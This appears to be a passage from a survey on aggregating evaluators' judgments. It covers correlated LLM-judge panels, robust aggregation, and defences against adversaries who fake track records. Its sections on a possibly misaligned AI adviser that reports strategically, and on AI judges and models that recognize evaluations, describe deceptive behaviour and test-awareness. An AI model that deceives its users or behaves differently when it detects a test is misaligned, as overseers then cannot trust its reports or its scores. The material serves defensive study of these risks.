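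## Panels of AI judges

An aggregator can also go badly wrong without an attack if its evaluators make the same mistakes. This is a problem for AI developers, who use language models to grade other models' answers because human graders can't keep up. A single judge has biases that affect every score it gives, such as a preference for long answers or for its own writing. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) report in *ROPOLL* that panels of smaller, cheaper models have become a practical alternative, and that their average score can be as good as or better than one large judge's score.

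The log-odds weights described earlier are optimal only if the evaluators' errors are independent given the right answer. Language models are trained in similar ways on much of the same text, so their errors are often correlated.

### Shared errors

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had been labeled by 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

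If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error rate varies as much as that of k/(1 + (k−1)ρ) independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding similarly correlated judges could never raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately chose many items on which people disagreed. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges on RewardBench, which contains pairs of answers in which one is better.

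Even highly accurate judges can make many of the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

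### Modeling the correlations

Physicists use the Ising model to describe magnets, in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbors. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, apply it to judges' votes. If Jⱼ is 1 when judge j votes "true" and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes, given the right answer, is proportional to

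exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ describes judge j's own tendency to vote "true", which depends on the right answer. The coupling Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote "true" together. The judges never see one another's votes, so a coupling describes a shared tendency rather than actual influence.

When the couplings are the same for true and false claims, they cancel out of the likelihood ratio. The best rule is still a weighted vote, but each judge's weight reflects only what that judge adds to the others. Suppose judge 1 is right 80% of the time, and judge 2 gives the same verdict as judge 1 90% of the time, whatever the truth. Judge 2 is then right 74% of the time, so an aggregator that assumes independence gives it a weight of 1.05. If both verdicts are "true", this aggregator calculates a 92% probability that the claim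 is true. The correct figure is 80%, because judge 2 adds no information and should have a weight of zero.

When the dependence between judges' votes varies with the right answer, agreement between two judges is itself evidence about that answer, and no weighted vote can fully use it. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in this case, combining votes as if the judges were independent can keep producing mistakes no matter how many judges there are, even if each is better than chance.

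Suppose a panel has 1,000 judges. On false claims, about 30% of them vote "true". On true claims, their votes tend to agree, with about 90% voting "true" three times out of four and about 10% doing so the rest of the time. Each judge is therefore right 70% of the time on both kinds of claim. When only 100 judges vote "true", the claim is true, because a false one would have received about 300 "true" votes. An aggregator that assumes the judges are independent is almost certain that the claim is false. If half of all claims are true, this aggregator is wrong 12.5% of the time. A rule that concludes "true" whenever more than 80% of the judges vote the same way, whether "true" or "false", and "false" otherwise, is almost always right.

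Real panels are much smaller, so Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested ten language models as judges on three tasks. The models decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was accurate. The aggregators learned only from these votes, without known answers.

| Task | One vote each | Weighted, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings for both answers | Ising, separate couplings |
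|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The Ising models beat the weighted vote by 6 to 10 percentage points. Using separate couplings for good and bad items added little, even on the summary task, where the judges were nearly independent on bad summaries and strongly coupled on good ones. With ten judges, a model with separate couplings has 111 numbers to estimate, compared with 21 for the independent model, and the summary task had only 1,000 items to learn from.

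These results qualify Kohli's conclusion that better aggregation can't make up for correlated judges. The established methods he tried, Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, but both methods assume independence. However, the main comparison by Balasubramanian and colleagues leaves out the best single judge, which matched or beat the whole panel in most of Kohli's tests. An Ising model might therefore improve a panel without making it worth the cost.

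It is also unclear whether choosing judges from different companies helps. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, both made by Anthropic, were the most strongly coupled pair on all three tasks. But Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

### The judge who disagrees

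The best judge on a panel can look consistently wrong if it often disagrees with a majority whose errors are correlated. Suppose most judges prefer elaborate answers, so their majority is right on only 35% of a batch in which the plainer answer is usually better. Another judge is right on 80% of the batch, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. It agrees with the majority on 41% of the items (0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2). An aggregator that scores judges by their agreement with the majority gives this judge a weight of −0.36 and inverts its verdicts, although the correct weight is +1.39.

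If the majority were right 72% of the time, as in Kohli's test, the same judge would agree with it 63% of the time. Its weight would be too low, at 0.54, but still positive. When errors are unrelated, a judge that disagrees with the majority more often than it agrees is worse than chance only if the majority is better than chance on the same items. A large majority doesn't resolve this sign ambiguity, because nine judges may provide only as much evidence as two independent ones. The errors may also be negatively related. If the judge and the majority are each right 60% of the time but never wrong on the same item, they will agree only 20% of the time.

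Hossain and colleagues found signs that groups of correlated judges outvote better judges. On 319 RewardBench pairs where the majority of ten judges was wrong, removing one correlated group corrected the verdict on 104. That count leaves out correct majorities that the removal would have overturned, so it doesn't show that developers should remove such groups. The researchers also tried ranking verdicts by how much support came from outside a correlated group and keeping only those with the most. This worked when they created the type of error it was designed for, but no such method consistently beat plain majority voting.

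An aggregator that ignores correlations between judges can be wrong even when it has each judge's exact accuracy. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an artificial example with three judges, in which judges 1 and 3 are worse than chance. When judge 1 votes "false" and the other two vote "true", an aggregator that assumes independence inverts the votes of judges 1 and 3 and calculates a 97% probability that the claim is true. The correct probability is 4%, because judges 2 and 3 almost never both vote "true" on a true claim. This combination of votes is rare, however, and assuming independence lowers accuracy over all combinations only from 86.2% to 83.8%.

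### Replacing the average

Some judges fail for reasons unrelated to the answer. If a judge's reply is garbled, for example, the software that reads it may record a score of zero. Acharya and colleagues found that this happened in 0.6% of cases on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the rate for the smallest model was 33%. They treat each score as either genuine but noisy or arbitrarily corrupted. A single corrupted score can move an average any distance, so their method, RoPoLL, replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores.

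For a single score, RoPoLL uses the ordinary median. If three judges give 3, 4 and 1,000, the average is about 336 and the median is 4. When judges score several qualities at once, each judge's scores form a point in space. RoPoLL starts at the average of these points, weights each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, recalculates the average, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. A judge that gives 0 for accuracy and 5 for clarity might look normal on each scale but still get little weight, because the combination can be far from everyone else's.

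An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can move its result arbitrarily far. For the geometric median, this is about one half, the highest possible for any estimator whose result shifts by the same amount when every score does. A panel of three judges that uses the geometric median can therefore tolerate one corrupted judge but not two.

Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three judges on data with reference scores, corrupting individual scores at random. Their most dramatic result came from corrupted scores far outside the permitted range of 0 to 4. With 40% of the scores corrupted this way, the typical error was about 4,951 when the scores were averaged and 9.2 with RoPoLL. Neither result is usable, and a simple check for impossible scores would have caught most of the corruption. RoPoLL's error is large because at least two of the three scores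 are corrupted about 35% of the time.

A more realistic test replaced 30% of the judges' scores with random combinations of the highest and lowest permitted values. RoPoLL reduced the typical error from about 1.45 to 1.18. On clean data, it increased the error by 0.9% in the median case and by 6.4% at most, which seems a reasonable trade-off for the protection.

RoPoLL improved little on the average when corrupted scores were reversed, so that a 4 became a 0. The geometric median can reduce the influence of reversed scores, but it can't flip them back. It also can't protect against errors that most of the panel shares. If two of three judges have the same bias, the accurate third judge is the outlier and has little influence on RoPoLL's result.

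### Advice from an AI that might be misaligned

A user with only one adviser can't look for outliers. In *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026), the user knows how likely an AI adviser is to be aligned, meaning that it honestly reports its beliefs, and how informative its honest reports would be. She doesn't know what a misaligned adviser would do and can't check the reports she receives, so she chooses the rule that gives her the best result in the worst case.

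Suppose the adviser knows whether a claim is true, both answers are equally likely, and the adviser is aligned with probability 30%. If the user follows its advice, she is guaranteed to be right only 30% of the time. If she ignores it and guesses, she is right 50% of the time. If she reverses it, she could always be wrong, because a misaligned adviser can also tell the truth. Reversing therefore has the worst guarantee of the three, however likely the adviser is to be aligned. Reversing would be right 70% of the time if she knew that misaligned advisers always lie, but in the model she cannot know this.

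When the adviser reports a probability, the user should accept moderate reports and treat more extreme ones as if they were at the nearest edge of a "trust region". For example, suppose a claim has a prior probability of 50%, an honest report is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the user wants to minimize her squared error. If the adviser is 90% likely to be aligned, Dworczak and Smolin's equations give a trust region from 24% to 76%, so she should treat a report of 99% as 76%. If the adviser is 99% likely to be aligned, the region is 8% to 92%. If the adviser is at most 50% likely to be aligned, the region shrinks to the prior, and she should ignore the adviser.

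A decision-maker with only two possible actions and no information of her own should either follow all the advice or ignore it. If approving every loan would earn a bank $3 million on the good loans and lose $1 million on the bad ones, the bank should follow an adviser only if it is more than 75% likely to be aligned, because approving everything already earns $2 million. With more than two possible answers, advice can be useful even from an adviser that is probably misaligned. With ten equally likely answers and an aligned adviser that would know the right one, a probability above 10% can be enough, because a misaligned adviser has to spread its lies over the nine wrong answers to hide the truth.

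In this model, nobody designs the adviser's behavior or commits the adviser to it, and the user doesn't have to commit to her rule in advance. Dworczak and Smolin prove that, when the possible reports and the user's own information are finite, a misaligned adviser has a strategy against which the user's rule is the best response to every report. They recommend that people using AI advice decide beforehand which outputs to act on directly and which to check further. The hardest part would be estimating the probability that the adviser is aligned, which the model takes as given.

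### Judges that recognize a test

A track record can help with that estimate only if an AI system behaves the same on test items as in normal use, and some AI systems can recognize a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's audits of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model linked this awareness to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but that the company says little about how the awareness changed the model's behavior.

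These audits were about alignment, so they don't show that a judge grades differently when it recognizes a known-answer item. But if a judge is right 90% of the time on items it recognizes as tests and 60% of the time on others, an aggregator will give it a weight of 2.2 when the weight should be 0.4. A larger test will correct this only if the judge can't distinguish test items from real ones.

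## Defences and what each costs

An attacker who gets easy questions wrong on purpose and an AI judge that recognizes a test both exploit the weight an aggregator calculates from their track records. The simplest defence is to change how the aggregator calculates that weight.

### Rules for the weight

In the earlier example, nine honest evaluators with weights of 0.85 and two attackers with weights of −3.93, the result of 50 deliberate errors each, all judge a true claim correctly, and the aggregator still concludes "false". It could avoid this in several ways:

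- A cap limits the size of any weight, positive or negative. A cap of 2.2 treats nobody as more than 90% likely to be right or wrong, and a cap of 0.85 gives nobody more influence than one of the honest evaluators.
- Clipping sets negative weights to zero and leaves positive ones alone.
- The aggregator can assume that everyone is either honest and right 70% of the time, or a suspect whose votes are noise. Fifty errors then reduce an evaluator's weight to zero, and fifty right answers earn it only 0.85. The sensor-network center of Abrardo and colleagues does something similar when it assumes that liars flip half their reports.

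The table shows the total in the example, then the share of important claims that the group judges correctly in three situations. On their own, the honest evaluators would be right 90% of the time.

| Rule | Total in the example | Two attackers with bad records vote truthfully | Two attackers with perfect records vote falsely | Two sincere evaluators are wrong 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
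| Invert | −0.24 | 0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| Cap at 2.2 | 3.23 | 20% | 20% | 99.6% |
| Cap at 0.85 | 5.93 | 73% | 73% | 97% |
| Clip at zero | 7.63 | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Treat suspects as noise | 7.63 | 90% | 73% | 90% |

The cap of 2.2 is less effective than the example suggests. It protects a unanimous verdict, but the attackers still win if fewer than eight of the nine honest evaluators are right.

Clipping gives up the extra accuracy that sincere but consistently wrong evaluators could provide, so the group here is right 90% of the time instead of 99.6%. Whether that is worth it depends on how likely the two extra evaluators are to attack on this claim. Clipping does better than inversion once that probability exceeds about 10%, and better than the cap of 0.85 once it exceeds about 29%. Treating suspects as noise also gives a real expert no more weight than anyone else. If the two extra evaluators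 were right 98% of the time, the group would be right 97% of the time instead of 99.6%.

### Systems that clip

EigenTrust is a reputation system for file-sharing networks, in which people download files from one another's computers, called peers. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced it to deal with peers that send fake files. Each peer scores the others by adding 1 for a good download and subtracting 1 for a bad one. It sets negative totals to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that its trust in all other peers adds up to one. It then collects the trust values held by the peers it trusts, weights them by its own trust in those peers, and repeats this until the values settle. If the algorithm kept negative totals, a good score from a distrusted peer would lower the trust value of the peer it rated.

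Kamvar and colleagues give mainly practical reasons for clipping. It keeps values between 0 and 1, so the network doesn't have to rescale them in every round, which would take a lot of work in a large network. They acknowledge that clipping makes a peer with a bad record look the same as one that nobody has dealt with. EigenTrust gives peers with zero trust a 10% chance of selection so that newcomers can build a reputation, but peers with bad records share that chance.

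In simulations where 40% of the peers were malicious, the system reduced fake downloads from about 87% to 10% of all downloads. Malicious peers did more damage by sending good files half the time, which raised the share of fakes to 28%. They needed fewer good uploads when some of them sent only good files and used their reputation to vouch for others that sent only fakes. The group then had to upload about 400 good files to achieve 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when every malicious peer mixed good and bad files.

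Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust does not address a peer that sends a virus in every hundredth file. After 100 downloads, that peer would score 98, while an honest peer that makes mistakes 5% of the time, the rate assumed in the simulations, would score only 90.

*FLTrust* (2020) applies clipping to the kind of shared training that Park and Lee study. The server computes its own update from about 100 trusted examples and scores each machine's update by how similar its direction is. The highest score is 1, and an update that points the opposite way would get a negative score, which the server sets to zero. The server also scales all updates to the same length, so a machine can't gain influence by sending a huge one.

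On a handwritten digit recognition task, with 20 of 100 machines malicious, the network's error rate was 5% to 6% under every attack. Without clipping it was at least 90%, no better than guessing among ten digits. But the version without clipping also had an error rate of 28% when nobody attacked, compared with 5% for the full method, so the result is weaker evidence against inversion than it appears. A likely reason for the 28% error rate is that the server divides by the sum of the scores. If some scores are negative, the sum can be close to zero or below it, which would magnify or reverse the whole update. Park and Lee's method doesn't divide by this sum, and it benefited from inverting constant liars.

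*FLTrust* depends on its trusted examples being representative. When 60% of them showed the same digit, the error rate under the worst attack was only 13%. When 80% did, an attack designed specifically for *FLTrust* raised the error rate to 90%. The server also can't rely on the trusted examples alone, because a network trained only on them was wrong 21% of the time.

### Counting suspects as one voice

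Clipping and capping both treat evaluators one at a time, so an attacker can still gain by opening more accounts. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, propose a method that finds the suspects as a group and gives the whole group a single vote. It has four steps:

1. Calculate how often each pair of annotators agrees.
2. Split the annotators into two groups. Honest annotators who make independent errors agree about as often as their skills predict, while annotators who coordinate their answers don't fit this pattern.
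3. Decide which group is honest, either by assuming that it is the larger one or by finding the group that contains an annotator already known to be honest.
4. Combine the suspects' answers into one answer per question, add this to the honest annotators' answers as if it came from one more person, and combine them all with the Dawid–Skene method.

The last step can still invert the suspects' combined answer, but it should count that answer as one vote. In the example with nine honest evaluators, the two attackers would subtract 3.93 instead of 7.86, and the total of 3.69 would give the right answer. Opening ten more accounts wouldn't help them. But one vote with a weight of −3.93 can still overturn most narrower majorities, so the aggregator should cap or clip that weight too.

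Traganitis and Giannakis tested the method on 60 simulated annotators and 5,000 questions with three possible answers. The adversaries agreed on wrong answers to half of the questions and answered the rest correctly. As the number of adversaries grew, the accuracy of the ordinary Dawid–Skene method quickly fell to about 50%, presumably because it accepted their wrong answers. The new method identified almost all of the adversaries. With one trusted annotator, it was the most accurate method at most proportions of adversaries, including some above one half. It also usually did best on six real crowdsourcing datasets with simulated adversaries, although on some of them it did worse when only 10% of the annotators were adversaries.

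The method needs more honest annotators than the square of the number of possible answers, which means at least five for yes-or-no questions and 26 for questions with five options. It also fails against careful attackers. When adversaries imitated honest mistakes on most questions and coordinated on only a few, the method put everyone in one group and detected nobody. Attackers who coordinated only on one important question would leave even less evidence.

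Honest evaluators can also look like a coordinated group. Ibrahim and colleagues give the examples of annotators with the same training and sensors placed close together, whose errors are related. Their survey covers methods that give each such group one shared answer, and reports clear improvements over methods that ignore the dependence. Merging a group loses little if its errors are shared. But if an aggregator mistakenly merges three independent evaluators who are each right 70% of the time, their unanimous verdict gets a log-odds weight of 1.29 instead of 2.54.

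### Dropping the extremes

An aggregator can also ignore track records, so that an attacker gains nothing by faking one. Guo and Kong look for the rule with the best worst case when up to k of the n experts are colluding adversaries. If the experts answer "true" (1) or "false" (0) and there aren't too many adversaries, the best rule is to drop the k lowest and k highest answers and average the rest. With 11 experts and up to two adversaries, nine "true" answers and two "false" ones average 1 after the drop, and seven "true" and four "false" average 5/7, about 71%.

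Guo and Kong measure a rule by its regret, which is how much its average error exceeds that of someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how the honest experts' mistakes are related. If "true" and "false" are equally likely and honest experts are right 70% of the time, the worst-case regret is 0.30 with no adversaries and 0.39 with two among 11 experts. It reaches 0.50 when two in seven are adversaries, at which point the aggregator does no better than answering "50%" every time. Worst-case regret is high even without adversaries because the honest experts can make the same mistakes.

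The aggregator also requires an estimate of k, the number of adversaries. If two of the 11 experts are adversaries, the worst-case regret is 0.39 when the aggregator is set for two and 0.41 when it is set for one. Setting it for three raises the regret to 0.45 because it then discards too many honest answers.

In practice the rule may not be much better than a simple majority vote. Guo and Kong trained 100 image classifiers and added adversaries that always contradicted the majority. A version of the rule that follows one of the remaining answers at random was right about 96% of the time. A majority vote did about as well, because the classifiers were accurate enough for the majority to usually be right despite the adversaries.

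Like RoPoLL's median, this rule gives a reliable expert no more influence than an unreliable one, so it loses the accuracy that log-odds weights added in Shapley and Grofman's example.

### A budget for damage

Online recommendation systems can't easily drop track records, because they use them to learn which people's tastes match a user's. The influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami describe in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), lets people earn influence but limits the total harm they can do with it.

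The system handles ratings one at a time, and before and after each one it records its prediction of what the target user will think of the item. When the user later rates the item, the system calculates how much the earlier rating reduced the prediction error and adds that amount to the rater's balance, or subtracts the difference if the error increased. Each new account starts with a small allowance of c/n, where c is the most total damage the system will tolerate and n is the number of fake accounts it should withstand. The limiter shrinks the effect of each rating so that the worst possible result can't exceed the rater's balance. An account can therefore never do more than c/n of net damage, and n accounts together can't do more than c.

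For example, let c be 1 and n be 100, and measure damage by squared error. A new account has an allowance of 0.01, so it can move a prediction of 50% only to about 51%. If its rating is right, its balance roughly doubles. After four right ratings it can move the next prediction from 50% to 62%, and after seven, to 94%. A hundred fake accounts can together do at most as much damage as turning one perfect prediction into a completely wrong one.

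The limiter also removes most of the advantage of lucky guessing. An attacker who opens many accounts and keeps those that happen to do well gains influence only by improving predictions, and the limiter counts that improvement against any later damage.

This defence puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because their ratings have little effect at first. Resnick and Sami prove that the information the system loses from each honest rater grows in proportion to the logarithm of n/c. In the example, protecting against 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 would require about seven more right ratings before a newcomer had the same influence. They also prove that no system with the same guarantee can avoid such a loss, because it takes many ratings to distinguish an informed person from a lucky guesser. To withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, a system would have to ignore everyone's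 ratings.

The guarantee has two gaps that matter for selective errors. It gives an error on a $10 item the same weight as one on a $10,000 item, so an attacker can gain influence on cheap items and use it on an expensive one. It also counts only the immediate effect of a rating. Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker who knows the recommendation algorithm can work out how a rating will change later predictions. If the algorithm inverts unreliable raters, an attacker could earn a positive balance from deliberate errors, since the inverted ratings would improve the predictions.

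Another limit comes from the user's own ratings. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) proves that, for a broad class of recommendation algorithms, the distortion caused by manipulated data is at most

(1/m) ln(1/(1−r)),

where m is the number of products the user has already rated and r is the share of the data that comes from manipulators. If half the data is fake, the limit is 0.069 for a user with ten ratings and 0.0069 for one with a hundred. The user's ratings show which patterns in the data match their taste, so the fake patterns lose weight. New users have the least protection.

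*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* offers a similar guarantee for people who must repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Its protocol limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user, and the worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the number of interactions. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share the system.

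### Records that are hard to manufacture

An attacker benefits from selective errors only if it can tell which questions are unimportant. An aggregator can make this harder by hiding known-answer items among the important questions and drawing them from the same source. If 20% of the important-looking questions are tests, an evaluator that lies on every important-looking question tells four undetected lies on average before it fails a test. With 5%, the average rises to 19. The aggregator has to combine this with clipping or a low cap, because under inversion a failed test gives the attacker the negative weight it wants. Hidden tests can't protect a question that the attacker recognizes, such as one about its own product. They also take a lot of work, since someone has to establish the right answers to questions as hard as the important ones.

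Weighting scores by stakes addresses the problem more directly. When an aggregator decides a $10,000 question, it could count each past answer on a $10 question as a thousandth of an answer. Fifty errors on $10 questions would then give an attacker a weight of −0.05 instead of −3.93. To reach −3.93, the attacker would have to be wrong on questions worth $500,000 in total. This works equally well against an attacker who builds a good record on $10 questions. But an honest evaluator who has been right on 700 of 1,000 such questions would have a weight of only 0.27 instead of 0.85. The aggregator also may not know the real stakes, because a review of a cheap product can be worth a lot to its manufacturer.

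Keeping a separate record for each topic stops an attacker from earning influence on sports trivia and using it on medical questions. The attacker can still earn influence on easy questions within the same topic. Separate records are also shorter, which makes lucky streaks more likely to pass for skill. Someone who guesses on five yes-or-no questions in each of ten topics has a 27% chance of a perfect record in at least one of them.

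The aggregator can also let old results fade. If a record never counts for more than about ten answers, as in the BLADE example, no weight can exceed 2.4 in either direction. This cap limits what an attacker can do with an account that has a long history. The drawback is that an account regains weight too easily after a lie. One lie reduces the weight of an account with a long perfect record from 2.4 to 1.6, but ten more right answers bring it back to almost 2.1. Without fading, an account with 50 right answers would need 51 more to recover from one lie.

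None of these measures makes it hard to open many accounts. Kamvar and colleagues suggest requiring newcomers to solve a puzzle that computers can't, such as reading distorted text, though computers have since become good at many of these. A fee would serve the same purpose. With free accounts, the cheapest attack on the nine honest evaluators used 12 accounts with one error each. If opening an account cost as much as 20 errors, the cheapest attack would use three accounts with 12 errors each, raising the total cost from 12 errors to 96. Such a fee deters attackers with little to gain, but someone with $10,000 at stake may be happy to pay it. It might also keep out honest people who have little to gain from taking part.

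An aggregator can guard against lucky records by setting a stricter threshold. A guesser has less than a 1% chance of answering seven yes-or-no questions in a row correctly, but if 1,024 accounts are all guessing, about eight of them will do it. To keep the chance that any of them passes below 1%, the aggregator would have to require 17 in a row. An honest evaluator who is right 70% of the time would almost never manage that, so the aggregator should count right answers over a longer record instead. The evaluator would then need about 114 answers for an even chance of passing, compared with 34 if there were only one account to test. The stricter threshold doesn't stop attackers who know the answers, and it works against guessers only if the aggregator includes the accounts an attacker has abandoned when setting it.

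### Betting against a manipulator

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The price serves as an estimate of the event's probability, so nobody has to calculate a weight for each trader. A trader who wants to move the estimate has to risk money, and the more wrong the price is, the more others can earn by correcting it. If the evidence supports a probability of 60% and a manipulator pushes the price up to 80 cents, anyone who sells at that price gains an average of 20 cents per contract.

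Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that a manipulator can make a market's price more accurate. In their model, one trader wants the price to be close to some target, and the others know this but aren't sure what the target is. They correct for the target they expect, so the average target has no effect on the price. (A known bias is harmless in Sethi and Yildiz's model for the same reason.) The uncertain part of the target adds noise, which makes it more profitable to be well informed. More traders then have a reason to study the question, and their trades can improve the price by more than the manipulator worsens it.

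The argument requires traders who know that someone might be manipulating the price, can find out more about the question, and have enough money to bet on what they learn. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi tested how well real markets correct themselves in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025). They made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, and tracked the prices afterward. The effects faded over time but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading, or an outside source of probability estimates were harder to manipulate.

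These results don't contradict Hanson and Oprea's model, because the traders on Manifold had no particular reason to suspect manipulation and may have taken the trades for new information. Play money also gives people less reason to look for mistakes. But the experiment shows that a wrong price can last long enough to affect a decision, especially on an obscure question. A manipulator who profits from that decision may be willing to lose the bets. Resnick and Sami point out that a trader can also mislead later traders on purpose and profit from their mistakes, although this is harder in a market than in a recommendation system. An organization that relies on a market can attract more informed traders by subsidizing it, but it has to pay for information on every question, including those nobody would have tried to manipulate.
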